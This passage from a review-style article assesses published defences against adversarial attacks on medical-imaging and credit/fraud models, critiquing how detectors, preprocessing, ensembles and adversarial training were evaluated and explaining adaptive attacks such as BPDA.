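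The response to an alarm depends on who needs the result. A diagnostic system can withhold its result and send the scan to a doctor, as MedRDF does when it abstains or reports a low Robust Metric. It can also request a new image, which helps if someone altered the file after capture but not if the alteration came from something fixed to the lens. A bank can hold a payment until the customer confirms it, or, as in the contest, discard the suspicious transactions and score the rest. Xu, Evans and Qi point out that detection can also help services that customers query online to block attackers early. An attacker searching for a change that works will usually submit many that don't, and if the detector flags those failures, the operator can identify the account and block it before an attack succeeds.

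## Tests of diagnostic models against fixed attacks

Research on detecting attacks on medical images began with *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Ma, Niu and colleagues, 2019), which found the attacks surprisingly easy to detect. Ma, Niu and colleagues trained classifiers for the same three tasks as Finlayson and colleagues had the year before, again with ResNet-50. The classifiers were very easy to fool. PGD with ε = 1/255 cut accuracy to below 1% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs, whereas attacks on ordinary photographs often need a budget above 8/255.

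Besides FGSM and PGD, the team ran the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps, and a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), which works on the gap between the model's raw scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Of the four detectors they tested, two used kernel density and LID. The third was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, trained directly on the network's features. The fourth was a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two groups by the widest possible gap, trained on coarsely rounded features. The team trained each detector on attacks against one set of images and tested it on the same kind of attack against another set. The table gives the AUC against FGSM, then against PGD.

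| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% / 100% | 99.3% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| LID | 94.2% / 99.5% | 78.4% / 95.2% | 64.8% / 92.7% |
| Random forest, features | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.7% / 99.5% |
| SVM, rounded features | 98.9% / 99.9% | 87.6% / 92.1% | 86.5% / 95.5% |

These fixed attacks were designed with full access to the classifier but without accounting for the detector, so the good scores don't guarantee any level of performance against an adaptive attacker. A bad score is more conclusive, since knowing about the defence can only help the attacker.

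FGSM is the weakest of the four attacks, yet LID was worst at detecting it. Yao and colleagues' argument that attacks with many steps keep pushing the same features in the same direction would explain this, because FGSM takes only one step.

Ma and colleagues concluded that attacks on medical images are easier to detect than attacks on ordinary photographs, and they examined the network's attention and features to find out why. Attacking a photograph of a cat moved the network's attention from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat, whereas attacking medical images moved it from the lesion to regions irrelevant to the diagnosis. The network's features for a clean scan were also simple and active in only a small area, so any distortion stood out.

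This explanation seems plausible, but the comparison behind it is loose. The figures for photographs, often below 80% against FGSM and BIM, come from earlier papers that used different networks and settings. The skin test set also had only 107 images.

Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on FGSM or PGD alone and tested them on the other attacks. Every AUC was 100%, but this result is weaker than it looks because they used the same images for training and testing. Each detector had already been trained on the clean version and another attacked version of every test image. Ma and colleagues also suggested that an attacker might respond by concentrating the changes on the diseased region so that the features look normal.

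### Smaller perturbations

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, pointed out that many earlier studies had tested detectors at a single perturbation size. They used FGSM, PGD and BIM at several perturbation sizes to attack models that detect cancer in chest CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two of their five detectors were image networks (a ResNet and a DenseNet) retrained to tell clean scans from attacked ones. The other three were simpler classifiers that took a network's features as input. They trained all five with BIM as the only attack.

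The test sets held equal numbers of clean and attacked scans, so guessing would score 50%. At ε = 0.004, roughly 1/255, the ResNet detector classified every mammogram correctly under all three attacks. The random forest scored 58.8% against FGSM, rising to 67.7% when ε doubled to 0.008. On brain MRI the order reversed, which a hospital could not have predicted from the mammogram results. Against FGSM at ε = 0.004, the random forest scored 96.5% and the ResNet detector 73.3%.

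At some perturbation budgets, attacks already work while some detectors still miss many of them. On brain MRI, PGD at ε = 0.004 cut the model's accuracy from 92.4% to 7.65%, reversing nearly every diagnosis, and the DenseNet detector scored 80.5% at that budget. Joel and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the attacks hardest to detect are also the least harmful, but these results show that this is only partly true. Training a detector on smaller perturbations helps until they become too small for it to learn from.

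The results are also accuracies, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, two errors that would affect a radiology department very differently. On a balanced test set, 90% could mean that the detector misses a fifth of the attacks and raises no false alarms, or that it catches every attack and flags a fifth of the clean scans.

The same study compared detection with adversarial training. On a set of CT scans, half of them attacked, accuracy was 50.6% for the unprotected model, 75.6% for the model with a detector and 75.8% for the adversarially trained model. Detection did better on mammograms (76.4% against 66.6%), and adversarial training did better on MRI (87.9% against 74.1%). But attacked scans that the detector caught were excluded from the accuracy calculation, while the adversarially trained model had to diagnose them. The detector's 75.6% on CT is therefore the model's normal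 accuracy on clean scans, and the patients whose scans were attacked still have no result. That may be acceptable where a radiologist can take over, but it is less useful to a clinic that bought the model because it has no radiologist.

### Detectors that learn only from clean scans

Li, Pan and Zhu (2020), in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?*, argued that detectors like those of Ma and colleagues are limited to the kinds of attack they were trained on. Their detector is trained without any attacks. It models the features of clean scans in each class as a mixture of several bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, and flags any scan that falls far from all of them. This is more flexible than the Mahalanobis score, which uses only one distribution per class.

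They tested it on optical coherence tomography scans of the retina, with four possible diagnoses, against PGD at ε = 0.005. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.852 on an ordinary classifier and 0.973 on one they had trained adversarially with the help of unlabelled scans. These areas are hard to interpret because they depend on the mix of inputs. Only 136 of 1,000 attacks succeeded against the second classifier, and the detector had to separate those from 1,000 clean scans. A random ranking would score 0.12 if attacked scans are the class to be found, and 0.88 if clean scans are.

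Li and colleagues also counted total mistakes: wrong diagnoses of clean scans, wrong diagnoses of attacked scans that got past the detector, and clean scans wrongly rejected. For the ordinary classifier, despite an area of 0.852, the detector reduced mistakes by only about 8%, from 0.965 to 0.892 per pair of clean and attacked scans. With the adversarially trained classifier, the detector made almost no difference at ε = 0.005 (0.223 before, 0.215 after), because few attacks were getting through. When the budget doubled to 0.01, that classifier's accuracy under attack fell from 86.4% to 17.5%, and the detector roughly halved the mistakes, from 0.912 to 0.450.

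A detector can also use an image's frequencies. In *DFT-Based Adversarial Attack Detection in MRI Brain Imaging*, Najafi, Morsali and colleagues (2024) used the Fourier transform, which represents an image as a sum of waves from coarse to fine. They trained an autoencoder on the transforms of clean brain scans from a public set of 86,437 images covering four stages of dementia. If the autoencoder reproduces a new scan's transform poorly, the detector rejects the scan. In the test set, 37% of the scans were clean and the rest were split evenly among seven attacks at ε = 4/255 or 8/255. Three of the seven attacks alter mainly the coarse waves, which JPEG compression and smoothing largely preserve.

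Four classifiers scored between 40% and 62% on this mixture without the detector, and between 79% and 98% with it. The scores with the detector seem to be the classifiers' accuracies on the scans it let through, since they vary by classifier and never exceed the same classifier's accuracy on clean scans. Najafi and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and a detector that rejected half of the clean scans could produce the same figures. They also pool the seven attacks, so readers can't tell whether the coarse ones were harder to catch. With two variants of the detector, which measured distances in the autoencoder's short code or in its output, the scores were much lower, between 42% and 80%.

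### Detecting attacks with random noise

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) makes the most detailed recent claim. Its detector works like feature squeezing, but adds a little random noise to the input instead of squeezing it. On an attacked scan, the noise should move the prediction back towards the original diagnosis.

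The noise has a standard deviation of 3% of the pixel range. The operator adds it eight times, runs the model on each copy, and takes the median change in the predicted probability. The standard threshold is

$$\theta = 2 \cdot \mathrm{std}(t)$$

where t stands for the changes that the same noise causes in clean scans. If those changes follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of clean scans exceed the threshold in any one direction. The method needs no training and only nine runs of the model per scan.

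Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested three networks (ResNet50V2, InceptionV3 and ViT-B16) on children's chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. They used FGSM, BIM and PGD at strengths from 0.001 to 0.01, and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis. Across the 36 combinations, the detector caught 94.8% of attacks on average, with false alarms on 3.0% of clean scans. The worst result was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2. The best was 99.8%, for DeepFool on brain MRI with the same network. This figure appears in the abstract as accuracy, although it is a detection rate.

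An average of 94.8% at 3.0% would still be a strong result, but the attack programs stopped as soon as the diagnosis flipped, which may have made the attacks easier to detect. An attack that stops there may leave the scan only just past the model's decision boundary, where a little noise can flip the diagnosis back. Suppose the attack stops when the predicted probability of disease is 55%, and noise then lowers it to 20%. That change of 35 percentage points triggers the detector's alarm. If the attacker instead continues until the probability is 99.9%, and noise shifts the model's raw score by the same amount, the probability falls only to 99.5%, a change far too small to raise an alarm.

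Real attackers have no reason to stop early. In the 2018 demonstration, PGD ran for all 20 steps, and the models were on average 100% confident in their wrong answers. Noise might also undo some of those attacks, because a confident wrong answer can still depend on a pattern that noise easily disrupts, but the noise experiment did not test this. It also did not compare noise with a simpler rule that flags every scan with a probability near 50%. Most clean scans get a probability near 0 or 1, so that rule might have caught many of the same attacks.

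The two researchers also excluded every scan that the model had misdiagnosed before the attack, and every attack that failed. FGSM changed only 71% of diagnoses, and DeepFool only 62.6% on the InceptionV3 models, so excluding failed attacks removed many attempts. In a separate test of the ResNet model on chest X-rays, the researchers kept the failed attacks and chose the threshold by hand.

| Scans counted | Attacks detected | False alarms |
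|---|---|---|
| Correctly diagnosed scans, successful attacks only | 99.1% | 2.5% |
| Correctly diagnosed scans, all attacks | 93.8% | 3.0% |
| All 624 scans, all attacks | 86.1% | 3.0% |

The fall to 86.1% comes partly from 67 scans that the model had misdiagnosed before the attack, of which the detector flagged about 15. An attacker who wants a wrong diagnosis does not need to alter those scans, so 93.8% is probably the fairer estimate for this model. Failed attacks also do no direct harm, though flagging them can help expose an attacker. Leaving out failed attacks and misdiagnosed scans made the results look better, but stopping each attack as soon as the diagnosis changed probably matters more.

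In the same test, the detector appeared to work better on scans with a confident diagnosis. On the 429 scans for which the model's original prediction was within 0.2 of the correct answer, it caught 98.0% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1.8%. A hospital could not select scans this way, because it would need the correct answer and the model's prediction for the unaltered scan, and it has neither when it receives an attacked scan.

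Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tried five noise levels and found 3% the best overall, but they do not describe using a separate set of images to choose it. This may have slightly inflated the results. The size of the attack also matters. The largest perturbation was a third of the noise level, and DeepFool's smaller changes needed only 1% noise. This suggests that larger attacks would need more noise, which also disturbs clean scans.

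In their conclusion, the two researchers list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths, arguing that an attack resistant to noise is hard to create. But attackers have a standard way to create one, by averaging their gradients over many random draws of the noise. The researchers ran no adaptive attack on their own method, although they fault the Mahalanobis detector, which did worse in their tests, for being vulnerable to such attacks. They concede that their method would be weaker against visible patches.

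### Cleaning the scan

Preprocessing is harder than detection because the model must still give the right diagnosis afterwards. Ashraf and colleagues trained three pneumonia classifiers, which sorted children's chest X-rays into normal, bacterial and viral with 83% to 86% accuracy. FGSM and PGD attacks, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.4, reduced accuracy to between 28% and 38%, about the same as guessing among the three diagnoses. After their autoencoder cleaned the images, accuracy was still only between 31% and 49%.

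The paper reports an improvement of up to 16 percentage points, but even in the best case the classifier misclassified about half of the children. In one case cleaning lowered accuracy from 37% to 33%. One likely reason is that the autoencoder was trained only to copy 3,000 clean X-rays, not to remove anything from them. The paper also gives one classifier an accuracy of 84% on clean X-rays and, in another table, a weighted average recall of 0.38. These two measures are mathematically identical, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.

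Ashraf and colleagues' review of earlier work describes another learned denoiser, which Kansal and colleagues tested on COVID-19 classifiers in 2022. It raised accuracy by up to 74 points against white-box attacks. Against black-box attacks, which should be easier to stop, one version made no difference and two others lowered accuracy by 26 and 31 points.

In *S-E Pipeline*, Neha A S, Chaturvedi and Shafique (2024) isolated the lungs in chest X-rays, sharpened the resulting images or raised their contrast, and trained the classifier on images prepared in the same way. They report that this reduced the effect of FGSM by 86.58% on a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The figure compares how far the attack shifts the model's average predicted probabilities with and without the preparation, so it is not an accuracy.

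That measure is only loosely related to whether the diagnosis is correct. If an attack lowered the probability of the correct diagnosis from 95% to 5%, an 86.58% reduction in the shift would leave it at 83%, and the diagnosis would still be correct. The reduction for PGD on a smaller transformer was 36.25%, which would leave the probability at 38%, and the diagnosis would be wrong.

Neha A S and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings against FGSM on a conventional network. The reductions ranged from 0% to 84.70%, so the best figure partly reflects how many combinations they tried. In those tests, the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.001. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one grey level, so saving the attacked image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round the change away.

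### What cleaning costs when nobody attacks

Ashraf and colleagues do not report accuracy on clean X-rays that have passed through the autoencoder, although nearly every scan in normal use would be clean. Rao and colleagues did measure how preprocessing affects clean images. They used CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays, and averaged the AUC over six labels. An unprotected DenseNet scored 0.878 on clean images. Adding pixel deflection and non-local means in front of it lowered that score to 0.703, a loss of nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

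Under PGD at ε = 4/255, the model protected by the filter scored 0.688, almost the same as on clean images. The filter therefore removed most of the attack's effect, but also a large part of the diagnostic information. Adversarial training reduced the clean score much less, to 0.876, and the model still scored at least 0.80 when Rao and colleagues attacked it directly, which is higher than the filtered model's score on clean scans. The filter was tested only against attacks on the unprotected model. Adding the filter to an adversarially trained model raised its score only at attack budgets above about 0.03.

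Smoothing probably reduces performance more for fine lesions, but this experiment could not measure that. Five of the six labels were fluid around the lungs, fluid in the lungs, an enlarged heart, partly collapsed lung and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus), and the sixth was "no finding". The five conditions usually cover large areas of the image, while smoothing is most likely to erase small findings. Before using such a filter, a hospital would need to know its effect on sensitivity for each finding and lesion size, which an average AUC over large findings does not show.

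Detectors avoid this problem because the diagnosis still comes from the unaltered scan. But they raise false alarms, which can far outnumber real detections if attacks are rare.

### Several models instead of one

An ensemble helps only if its members fail on different scans, and Rao and colleagues provide some evidence on whether they do. They averaged the raw scores of three chest X-ray networks, attacked the average with PGD, and then tested the altered images on a fourth network that the attack had not used. They did this four times, leaving out a different network each time. The ensemble's AUC fell to 0.07 or 0.08, meaning it nearly always ranked a healthy patient as sicker than a sick one. The left-out network's AUC fell to between 0.10 and 0.36.

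The four networks had different designs, with between 8 million and 138 million parameters, but this did not protect the one left out. However, the attack budget was 0.3, many times larger than in the other studies here and large enough for the changes to be visible. The networks might disagree more usefully at smaller budgets. Averaging also gave the attacker a single target. A system that raised an alarm at any disagreement would have been a different test.

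MedRDF, which takes a vote among predictions for noisy copies of one scan, has better reported results. Ashraf and colleagues give its best result as 91.4%, from tests on COVID-19 images and small skin images against five attacks. A best result is a poor guide to the average, as the 99.8% in the noise test shows.

*Enhancing tumor deepfake detection in MRI scans using adversarial feature fusion ensembles* (Ali, Basha and colleagues, 2025) describes an ensemble for detecting brain scans in which someone has inserted a fake tumour or removed a real one. These changes are large and meaningful to a radiologist, unlike the faint patterns of FGSM or PGD, which the team used only in training to make the system more robust. The ensemble takes a weighted vote among classifiers that combine hand-designed edge features with features from a ResNet.

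On a set of 1,378 scans, 44% of them altered, Ali and colleagues report an accuracy of 91.5% and an AUC of 0.80. These figures are hard to reconcile, because with that mix of scans, an accuracy of 91.5% implies an AUC of at least about 0.81, and usually well above 0.9. Until someone explains the discrepancy, neither figure reliably shows how well the system works.

### Health records

There is much less evidence on health records than on images. Ashraf and colleagues summarise one test, which Watson and Al Moubayed published in 2021. Their detector uses explanation methods to estimate how much each entry in a record contributed to the model's prediction, and raises an alarm when the pattern looks abnormal. They tested it against PGD and CW attacks on two sets of hospital records and one of chest X-rays. Its best performance was between 78% and 88%, more than 10% better than earlier detectors,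 and it did not need retraining for each attack. These figures are well below those of Ma and colleagues, though the data and measures differ too much for a direct comparison.

*ROAST* (2026) presents a method for training the anomaly detectors that protect models predicting blood glucose or the risk of death from a patient's measurements. The method selects which patients to train on according to risk and adds attacked records to the training data. The experiments use three detectors. One measures the distance to the nearest normal records, another draws a boundary around normal data, and the third uses a generative network to learn how measurements change over time.

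In *ROAST*, the training sets with attacks contain as many attacked records as normal ones, so the researchers set the detectors' expected share of abnormal records to half. They kept that setting for the baseline detectors, which train only on normal records. A baseline that uses the expected share to set its threshold will therefore treat about half of its normal training records as suspicious. It will raise many false alarms, which can make a new method look precise by comparison.

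For the attacks on the intensive-care data, the researchers chose pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute because the highest recorded value was 130. If the altered records fall in that range, a one-line check for values above 130 would catch them all.

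## Tests of fraud and credit models against fixed attacks

Researchers have tested far fewer defences on financial models than on medical ones. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025), which introduces a reinforcement-learning attack on card-fraud detectors, identifies only a handful of earlier works on adversarial attacks in card fraud, and the two main ones attacked the same detection engine. The literature on anomaly detection for payments is much larger, but most of it concerns a different problem.

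### Detecting fraud and detecting altered records

A fraud detector looks for dishonest payments or applications, while a detector of adversarial records looks for records that someone has altered to mislead a model. If a thief buys a television with a stolen card and makes no effort to hide it, the payment is fraudulent but the record isn't adversarial, and a detector of adversarial records should let it through. If the thief chooses the shop, hour and amount so that the model will approve the payment, the record is both fraudulent and adversarial.

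The same tools are used to detect ordinary fraud and to detect attacks on models, so the results are easy to confuse. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) trains a small autoencoder on legitimate transactions and gives its reconstruction error to a fraud classifier as an extra input. Najafi and colleagues used an autoencoder in much the same way to catch attacks on brain scans, but in the fraud model a large error is a sign of ordinary fraud. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes an Amazon system that merges several risk scores in an "adversarial environment", where the adversaries seem to be fraudsters in general.

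A high score for catching ordinary fraud is no evidence that a system can catch altered records. It could even be misleading, because an anomaly detector flags payments that differ from legitimate ones, and an attacker alters a payment until the model classifies it as legitimate. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* (2025) runs a statistical outlier test on card payments with and without an adversary, but it measures the share of false alarms among flagged payments, which does not show how many altered frauds would get through.

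### A discriminator for card histories

The most detailed test of a detector on bank data appears in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records* (2021). Fursov, Morozov and colleagues attacked neural networks that read a customer's card transactions in order. The data came from three large financial institutions. Two of the models predicted the customer's age group, one predicted whether the customer would leave the bank, and one predicted loan default. None was designed to detect fraud.

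The attacker had no access to the target model and used a substitute trained on separate data. Some attacks replaced transactions in the customer's history and others appended new ones. Because merchant codes are categories, the team applied FGSM to the vector that represents each code inside the network and picked the code whose vector was nearest to the altered one. The other main attack, Sampling Fool, drew plausible transactions from a language model trained on card histories. It generated at least 100 altered histories per customer and kept the one that most worsened the substitute's prediction.

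The paper states that changing two transactions or fewer, on average, fools a model with a probability of at least 0.8. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, repeats the figure for black-box attacks. The paper's own black-box results support the claim on the two age datasets but not on the other two. Appending two sampled transactions changed up to 88% of predictions on the second age dataset, and 91% on the first when the target was a convolutional network. On the loan data, the strongest attack appended six transactions and changed 56% of predictions. The paper's formula also counts every changed prediction as a success, even if the original prediction was wrong, and the model for the first age dataset was right only 56% of the time.

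As a defence, Fursov and colleagues trained a second network, the discriminator, to classify whole histories as genuine or attacked. Half of the histories were attacked, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. Each table cell gives the share of predictions that the attack changed, followed by the discriminator's accuracy.

| Attack | Age, first set | Age, second set | Leaving | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
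| Sampling Fool, replacing | 55% / 50.0% | 71% / 62.3% | 31% / 66.1% | 22% / 42.2% |
| FGSM, replacing | 51% / 49.3% | 79% / 94.6% | 53% / 80.0% | 33% / 95.3% |
| Sampling Fool, appending | 51% / 99.8% | 75% / 98.6% | 38% / 96.7% | 27% / 98.8% |
| FGSM, appending | 53% / 100% | 81% / 99.5% | 54% / 99.1% | 56% / 100% |

The discriminator detected nearly all the appended transactions, including those sampled from the language model. When sampled transactions replaced existing ones, it did little better than guessing, and sometimes worse.

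### Why sampled replacements got through

FGSM selects the merchant codes that change the model's prediction most, and only a few codes have a large effect. The same codes therefore appear in many attacked histories, and a discriminator can learn them. On the first age set, only 11% of the transactions that FGSM appended were of a type already in the customer's history, compared with 80% of Sampling Fool's replacements.

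Fursov and colleagues also measured how plausible each altered history was, using perplexity:

$$PP(x) = P(x)^{-1/n}$$

P(x) is the probability that a language model assigns to the sequence of n transactions. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely transactions. Histories with sampled replacements had a perplexity of 4.3, compared with 17.8 for histories with transactions appended by FGSM. This comparison probably favours Sampling Fool somewhat, because a language model also generated its transactions.

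Appended samples had a perplexity of 6.0, making them less plausible than sampled replacements. One likely reason is that the language model had learned to fill gaps using the transactions on both sides, but at the end of a history it has only the earlier ones. The discriminator may also have learned to concentrate on the last few transactions, where all the appended attacks made their changes. FGSM's replacements escaped detection only on the first age set, where they altered fewer than two of 86 transactions on average. On the other three sets, they altered between 3.5 and 8.7.

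Fursov and colleagues consider appending transactions the realistic attack, because a customer can make a new purchase but usually cannot rewrite the bank's record of old ones. Judged against appending attacks, the discriminator did very well. But all of the attacks, including those that replaced transactions, were chosen to mislead the substitute model, with no penalty for looking suspicious to the discriminator. Sampling Fool's replacements evaded the discriminator only because they were plausible.

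Another discriminator did badly against an attack that was also not designed to evade it. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025) altered the past share prices of large US companies to change the slope of a model's 20-day forecast. A four-layer network trained to distinguish real price series from altered ones had an accuracy of 57% and a specificity of 28%, which appears to be the share of altered series it recognised. If half of the series were altered, it recognised 86% of the real ones. This result, though for share prices rather than card payments, is a reason not to expect 99% from every discriminator.

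### Legal values and locked fields

How well a validity check appears to work can depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the application form. Cartella and colleagues tested no defence, but they counted the illegal values that their attacks produced on German loan applications. Their first attempt, with a standard attack toolkit, fooled the model on none of the 82 applications because the attacks stopped once the risk score fell below 0.5, while the lender's model rejected anything above 0.192.

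With the threshold corrected, three attacks got all 82 applications past the model. Some of the values they produced were illegal, such as a negative number in a field that must be positive. The share was 87% for HopSkipJump, 47.6% for Boundary and 1.6% for ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's scores. A check for legal values would probably have stopped nearly every HopSkipJump application. But all three attacks still succeeded every time after the team restricted them to legal values and locked four fields. A researcher who tested the check only against the unrestricted HopSkipJump attack could have reported nearly perfect protection, even though an attacker would need only knowledge of the form to add the restrictions.

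Human review is another possible filter. Cartella and colleagues assumed that investigators would look at ten of the 20 fields. The Boundary attack originally altered about seven of those ten fields per application. When they steered it away from them, it altered about three, even with the four fields locked. They mention similar results on a public fraud dataset but give no figures. In their test on a live fraud detector, 35 of the 44 altered transactions received a lower risk score than the originals, although few got through.

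### Ensembles and preprocessing

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether an attack on one card-fraud model also works against an ensemble. A logistic regression model trained on the widely used public set of card transactions caught 92% of the frauds in the test data, but only 56% after an FGSM attack with ε = 2.2. A random forest that had caught 95% of frauds before the attack missed 34 of the 36 altered frauds that had evaded the logistic regression model.

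A random forest is already an ensemble, with each tree trained on a different random sample of the data, and like XGBoost it has no gradient for FGSM to follow. Neither property protected it. Fok and colleagues suggest that the two models had learned similar decision boundaries from the same data. Comparing the models' answers would not have helped much either, because they disagreed on only two of the 36.

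The attack is unrealistic. To protect customers' privacy, the dataset replaces most of the original fields with 28 principal components, which are mixtures of the original values. FGSM moved every component by 2.2, and nobody has shown that any real payment would produce those values. Fok and colleagues note that larger changes may make a fraud abnormal enough for an anomaly detector to catch, but they did not test one.

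Fursov and colleagues found that changing the network designs weakened an attack on one dataset and strengthened it on another. In their main experiments, the target and the substitute were both GRUs, a type of recurrent network, and FGSM's appended transactions changed 81% of predictions on the second age set. That fell to 20% when they prepared the attack on a convolutional network and aimed it at an LSTM, another recurrent design. On the first age set, the same switch raised the figure from 53% to 70%. An ensemble that mixes designs might therefore help with one bank's data but not another's. In FraudBench, Zeng and colleagues combine a wider range of models, averaging the fraud probabilities from logistic regression, XGBoost and a neural network.

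There is even less evidence on preprocessing. Fok and colleagues concluded in 2025 that noise filtering and data compression remained largely unexplored as defences for card-fraud models. That still seems true, since published measurements of how well clipping, rounding or denoising protects these models are hard to find.

### Comparing a record with its predicted class

An altered application may look normal among all applicants but odd among those the model approves. For example, many applicants have heavy card debt, but few approved applicants do. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) therefore compare each record only with genuine records from its predicted class, as the kernel density detector does for scans.

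They also warn about isolation forests, a common anomaly detector for tabular data. An isolation forest splits the data repeatedly at random values and counts the splits needed to separate each record from the rest. Extreme records separate quickly, but a record with ordinary values in a slightly inconsistent combination may not. Their experiments used data on hateful Twitter users, intensive-care patients and video quality, so the method's performance on loans or payments is unknown.

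Another proposal looks at the model's reasons for a decision. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a credit-default model with FGSM at ε = 0.05 and lowered its AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. Baviskar also calculated SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the input fields according to how much each contributed, and compared them before and after the attack:

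$$\cos(s, s') = \frac{s \cdot s'}{\|s\|\,\|s'\|}$$

Here s contains the SHAP values for the original record and s′ those for the altered one. A result of 1 means the relative contributions are unchanged. Similarity often fell before the AUC did, and Baviskar suggests using this as an early warning of attack. But the calculation needs the original record, and a lender under attack receives only the altered one. A lender could compare this month's average SHAP values with last month's, though an ordinary change in the mix of applicants would shift those too.

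### Adversarial training as the comparison

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, trained three types of model on nearly 400,000 Lending Club loans. Their FGSM and PGD attacks changed only what an applicant could plausibly misstate, such as income, debt and the purpose of the loan. The attacks lowered the AUC from about 0.90 to 0.86–0.87. After adversarial training on either attack, the AUC under both rose to 0.95–0.98, well above the score on unaltered applications.

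A defence should not make attacked records easier to classify than genuine ones. The table gives the share of eventual defaults caught by one of the models, a transformer. Salt-and-pepper noise sets some fields to their highest or lowest values.

| Training data | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.9% | 65.6% | 50.5% | 73.9% |
| Clean and FGSM | 68.4% | 94.4% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
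| Clean and all four attacks | 75.0% | 95.4% | 75.6% | 72.8% |

After training on FGSM attacks, the model caught 94.4% of defaulters when FGSM had altered their applications, but only 68.4% of the same defaulters when their applications were unaltered. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks shift the fields by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. The attacks also seem to have altered only the applications of borrowers who later defaulted, so the model could identify defaulters by detecting that particular shift.

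The retrained model caught 68.4% of unaltered defaults, down from 75.9%, mainly because it flagged fewer loans overall. Its AUC on clean data fell only slightly, from 0.905 to 0.901. Training on all four attacks gave more balanced results but did not improve the share of defaults caught under salt-and-pepper noise.

The alterations were also large. Niewzwaag and colleagues scaled each numerical field to between 0 and 1 and set ε at 0.1, so FGSM could change a value by up to a tenth of the field's range. If the highest income in the data were $1 million, FGSM could add $100,000 to an applicant's income, which is more than the average income of $74,203. Checking a payslip would expose the change. The team recommends plausibility checks and outside verification alongside adversarial training, but did not test them.

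Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) ran a more demanding test on about 34 million real online card transactions in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*. Their attacks changed only what a fraudster controls, such as the amount, time, location or card. They then updated the features that depend on those fields, calculating them exactly where possible and estimating the rest. Switching to another stolen card was especially effective because it resets features such as the number of payments the card has made that day. Input filters could not clean such a record because every value in it is genuine.

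During training, Melo and colleagues generated new attacks against each updated version of the model, so the model could not succeed just by recognising old ones. They measured performance only at false-alarm rates up to 1%, the range in which a bank would operate. Adversarial training prevented a fall in performance of about 30% under moderate attacks, but it also reduced performance on unattacked payments by 4% to 7%. Under the most aggressive attacks, the unprotected model did no better than guessing.

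## Tests of image defences against adaptive attacks

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels holds 196,608 values. An attacker who may raise or lower each value by one grey level, or leave it unchanged, can choose from 3 to the power of 196,608 images. A fixed attack such as PGD finds one that changes the diagnosis. A detector that catches this image may still miss very many others, and an adaptive attacker looks for one of those.

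### How attackers take a defence into account

The most direct way to defeat a detector is to add its score to the attack's goal. Let J be a loss that is small when the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and s the detector's suspicion score. A fixed attack lowers J alone. An adaptive attack lowers

$$J(x+\delta) + c \, s(x+\delta)$$

where c sets how much evading the detector matters. If the detector is a neural network, or a smooth formula such as kernel density, then s has a gradient and the attacker can follow it in the same way as the model's. The detector makes the attacker's problem harder, but it is still the same kind of problem.

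Some preprocessing doesn't make adaptive attacks any harder. Carlini and Wagner tested a filter that replaces each pixel with the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood. It undid 80% of attacks that were designed without accounting for it and had barely changed the model's answer. This averaging is the same arithmetic a convolutional network performs in each layer, so the filter and the model together form a network with one more layer. When Carlini and Wagner attacked that combined network, they didn't need to change the images any more than they had without the filter.

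Random defences call for averaging. Suppose the defence ψ adds different noise r on every run. A change that works for one draw of the noise may fail on the next, so the attacker looks for a change that works on average:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_r \big[ J(\psi_r(x+\delta)) \big]$$

In practice, the attacker estimates this from a sample of draws. The resulting change to the image is usually larger than the model alone would require, because it has to work across many draws at once. Randomness therefore helps somewhat, but much less than a test with a fixed attack suggests.

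Rounding causes a different difficulty for attackers. If a defence rounds greys to eight shades, a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero and attackers can't use it to improve the image. But over the whole range from black to white, the rounded value rises as much as the original, so its average slope is 1. An attacker can therefore use the real rounding step when checking an image and treat the slope as 1 when working out how to improve it. Researchers call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It also works roughly for JPEG compression and other steps that return an image close to their input.

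Gradient masking occurs when a defence hides the gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Mahmood, Gurevin and van Dijk (2020) warn in *Beware the Black-Box* that such a defence can withstand a white-box attacker but fail against a black-box one. This can happen because the white-box attacker relies on the gradient that the defence has corrupted, while the black-box attacker may compute a usable one on a stand-in model.

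### Ten detectors in 2017

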